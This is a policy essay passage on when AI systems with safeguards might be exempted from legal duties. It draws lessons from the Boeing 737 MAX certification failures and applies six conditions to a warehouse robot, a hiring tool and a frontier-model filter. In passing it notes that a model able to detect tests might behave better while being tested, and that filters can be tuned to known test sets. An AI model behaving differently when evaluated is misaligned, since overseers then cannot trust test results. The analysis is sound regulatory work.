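The pilots were the fallback, but Boeing had told them very little. AirInsight, summarising a congressional investigation, reports that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical and that pilots were largely unaware it existed. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News, but Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation.

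Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 but did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 28 October 2018. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report didn't mention the switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

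The FAA then estimated that the MAX, if left unchanged, would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit, and about 15 crashes over the fleet's life. It concluded that Boeing had to change the software, but judged that a new written procedure for pilots would control the risk until July 2019. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. One sensor showed the nose about 75 degrees up, while the other, which MCAS didn't use, showed a normal climb, so comparing the two would have revealed the fault.

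The FAA had accepted an operational safeguard in place of a design change, and the safeguard failed. No one had put together the relevant information. The FAA had received 216 reports about the type of sensor MCAS used, according to Courthouse News, but Boeing had not told the agency that MCAS relied on just one sensor.

Boeing's certification staff also had reasons not to speak up. In a 2016 survey, almost 40% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA employees' unions had questioned the growth of delegation. In *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019), they recall officials giving reasons for it, including a lack of resources and industry concerns about the FAA's role in the "critical path", the steps that determine how soon a project can finish.

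Reviewers disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation considered delegation appropriate and effective, and concluded that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. Both views are compatible with the narrower lesson that someone outside Boeing should have checked the assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

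### What Congress changed

Congress largely took this narrower view. In December 2020 it kept delegation but tightened the conditions:

- Manufacturers of large aircraft must disclose safety-critical information, including any poor handling that they use software to correct. Each failure to disclose can cost up to $1 million.
- The FAA may not delegate system safety assessments until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.
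- The FAA must approve each person who does delegated work, and interfering with that work is illegal.
- FAA employees can't receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

The legislative notes on CustomsMobile show that Congress also deleted an instruction to "delegate fully" to manufacturers. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a policy on design changes that the agency has since adopted. A change to a large aircraft counts as "major" if it would appreciably affect a characteristic that matters for airworthiness. A similar test would suit AI updates better than a general exception for minor ones.

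In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that Boeing's certification staff still lacked adequate independence and that the reformed certification process might not fully prevent undue pressure.

### Who pays when a safeguard fails

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Of this, $1.77 billion was for buyers of the aircraft, $500 million was for a fund for the crash victims' beneficiaries, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The fund comes to about $1.4 million for each person who died on the two flights, but no payment could reverse the loss to the passengers and their families.

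Companies will also tend to buy too little protection if they pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a second monitor costs €2 million and would prevent €5 million of expected harm, of which the company would pay €1 million. The company saves money by leaving the monitor out, although society as a whole would be €3 million better off with it.

Courts could help by making companies pay for all the harm they cause, as is often proposed, but victims would first have to discover what happened, prove it and find a company that can afford to pay. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may never learn of the mistake. A company's own judgement that its safeguards are sufficient therefore needs an outside check, even if its engineers are honest and skilled.

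### When performance-based rules work

An exemption for proven safeguards is a kind of performance-based regulation, which requires a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two others. Performance-based rules work best when the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Rules that require a particular technology work best when companies are similar enough for one solution to suit most of them. If companies differ and results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them, as food safety rules often do.

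A test can mislead regulators even when the result is easy to measure. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examined emissions rules for diesel engines. Regulators had a precise limit and good instruments, but Volkswagen had installed software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

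An AI developer could do something similar without meaning to cheat, by adjusting a filter until it passes a well-known set of test questions. A model that can detect tests might also behave better during them. Regulators therefore need tests that the developer hasn't seen, along with evidence from ordinary use.

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that regulators should instead require companies to manage their risks continuously. This approach suits general-purpose models, but it leaves little room to exempt companies that have installed safeguards, because their main legal duty would be to keep looking for risks and controlling them.

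Some regulators will lack the staff or expertise to check a company's claims about its safeguards. They can hire independent assessors, or accept only safeguards simple enough to verify. If they can do neither, the ordinary rule should continue to apply, because the company is the one asking for different treatment.

### Conditions for an exemption

Substitution is defensible when a safeguard meets all six of these conditions:

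- The exemption names one hazard and the legal duty that the safeguard replaces. Every other duty stays in force.
- Tests or analysis show that the safeguard reduces the hazard at least as much as the duty would.
- The safeguard works even if the AI and the sensors it relies on fail.
- Someone who doesn't profit from the product checks the design and its assumptions, with enough access to run new tests.
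- The company retests the safeguard after relevant updates and reports each failure.
- The ordinary duty returns automatically if the safeguard fails in a way that the exemption specifies in advance.

MCAS, the automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, would not have qualified as a replacement for legal requirements. One faulty sensor could trigger it, and the FAA had not checked how quickly pilots would respond. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after the first crash.

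The conditions will exclude some safeguards that work well, which costs companies money and may occasionally delay a safer design. These drawbacks are worth accepting when a failure could kill someone. For minor harms that are easy to reverse, a regulator could reasonably ask for less evidence.

The table applies the conditions to three systems: a warehouse robot with a conventional scanner that stops it near people, a hiring tool with an alarm that stops it if it treats groups unequally, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) with a filter.

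| Condition | Warehouse robot | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazard | Yes, hitting a person | Partly, since unfairness takes many forms | Only for one type of misuse at a time |
| Measurable effect | Yes, from stopping distances | Slowly, and with incomplete data | Partly, since attackers adapt |
| Independence from the AI | Yes | Yes for the alarm, but not for a reviewer who sees the score | Weak if the filter is a similar model |
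| Outside verification | Straightforward | Possible with access to applicants' data | Possible, but it needs rare expertise |
| Continued monitoring | Easy | Possible, but harm may come first | Possible only where the developer runs the model |
| Withdrawal on failure | Easy | Easy, but past rejections remain | Disruptive, and useless for downloaded copies |

### A geofenced warehouse robot

Suppose a robot uses AI to navigate a warehouse, and a geofence (a virtual boundary) keeps it out of the public areas. The geofence protects visitors but not the workers inside. To protect the workers, the robot has a laser scanner that uses no machine learning and cuts power to the motors when anything comes too close.

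An inspector can calculate how far ahead the scanner must detect a person. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 1.4 m in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 m in that time, so the scanner needs a range of at least 3.3 m. If shelves hide people until they are 2 m away, the robot has to slow to about 1.2 m/s near those shelves.

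If tests confirm these figures, the regulator could reasonably excuse the manufacturer from proving that the learned navigation system recognises people accurately, because the scanner protects people even if the navigation system fails to recognise them. The exemption should end if the robot hits someone or the scanner fails an inspection. It shouldn't cover other hazards, such as falling loads or battery fires.

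In the EU, this exemption would probably belong in machinery law, because the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. But if the employer also uses the robot's data to rate how fast people work, that is a separate use of AI, and the scanner is no reason to waive any of its duties.

### A hiring tool

BSA argues that using AI to check whether applicants have the required experience should count as a narrow procedural task, provided a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. This is convincing for a simple fact, such as whether someone holds a driving licence. It is less convincing when the AI has to decide whether ten years of part-time work, interrupted by caring for a child, amounts to the required experience, because that is a judgement about a person.

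The recruiter's review is also a weak reason for an exemption. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports a civil society group's objection that the draft pays too little attention to automation bias. If the recruiter sees only the applicants the tool ranked highest, the recruiter can't reconsider anyone the tool wrongly rejected.

An alarm for unequal treatment would be more independent, but it would act slowly. In the earlier example, a tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified men and 5% of qualified women. An employer would need data on about 1,500 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. By then the tool would have wrongly rejected about 75 women, 30 more than at the men's rate. The employer would also need to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers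 seldom find that out.

The employer should still install the alarm, but the alarm can't replace the duties to inform applicants, explain decisions and prevent discrimination. At most, a regulator could let the employer test for bias in a different way if an independent assessor finds that it works at least as well as the usual method.

### A frontier model

The developer of a frontier model might ask for relief from legal requirements because a filter blocks help with biological weapons. Even if the filter worked perfectly, it would not stop fraud, cyberattacks or an agent deleting a customer's files. Each hazard would need separate evidence, and the developer can't list every use in advance. BSA notes that providers of general-purpose systems may have no effective control over, or visibility into, what their customers do with them. That may justify giving customers some of the responsibility,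 but it also means the provider can't vouch for the safety of those uses.

Outside experts can test the filter, but a good result applies only to the attacks they tried and the version they tested. A regulator could accept that result as a reason to let the developer use its own type of filter instead of a prescribed one. The regulator shouldn't waive the duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, because it would learn through these duties that the filter had stopped working.

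If a filter fails on a model that the developer runs itself, a regulator could restore the developer's ordinary legal duties and restrict the dangerous capability until the developer repairs the filter. Neither step would affect copies that people have already downloaded, so developers should get no exemption for adding a removable filter to a model that anyone can download.
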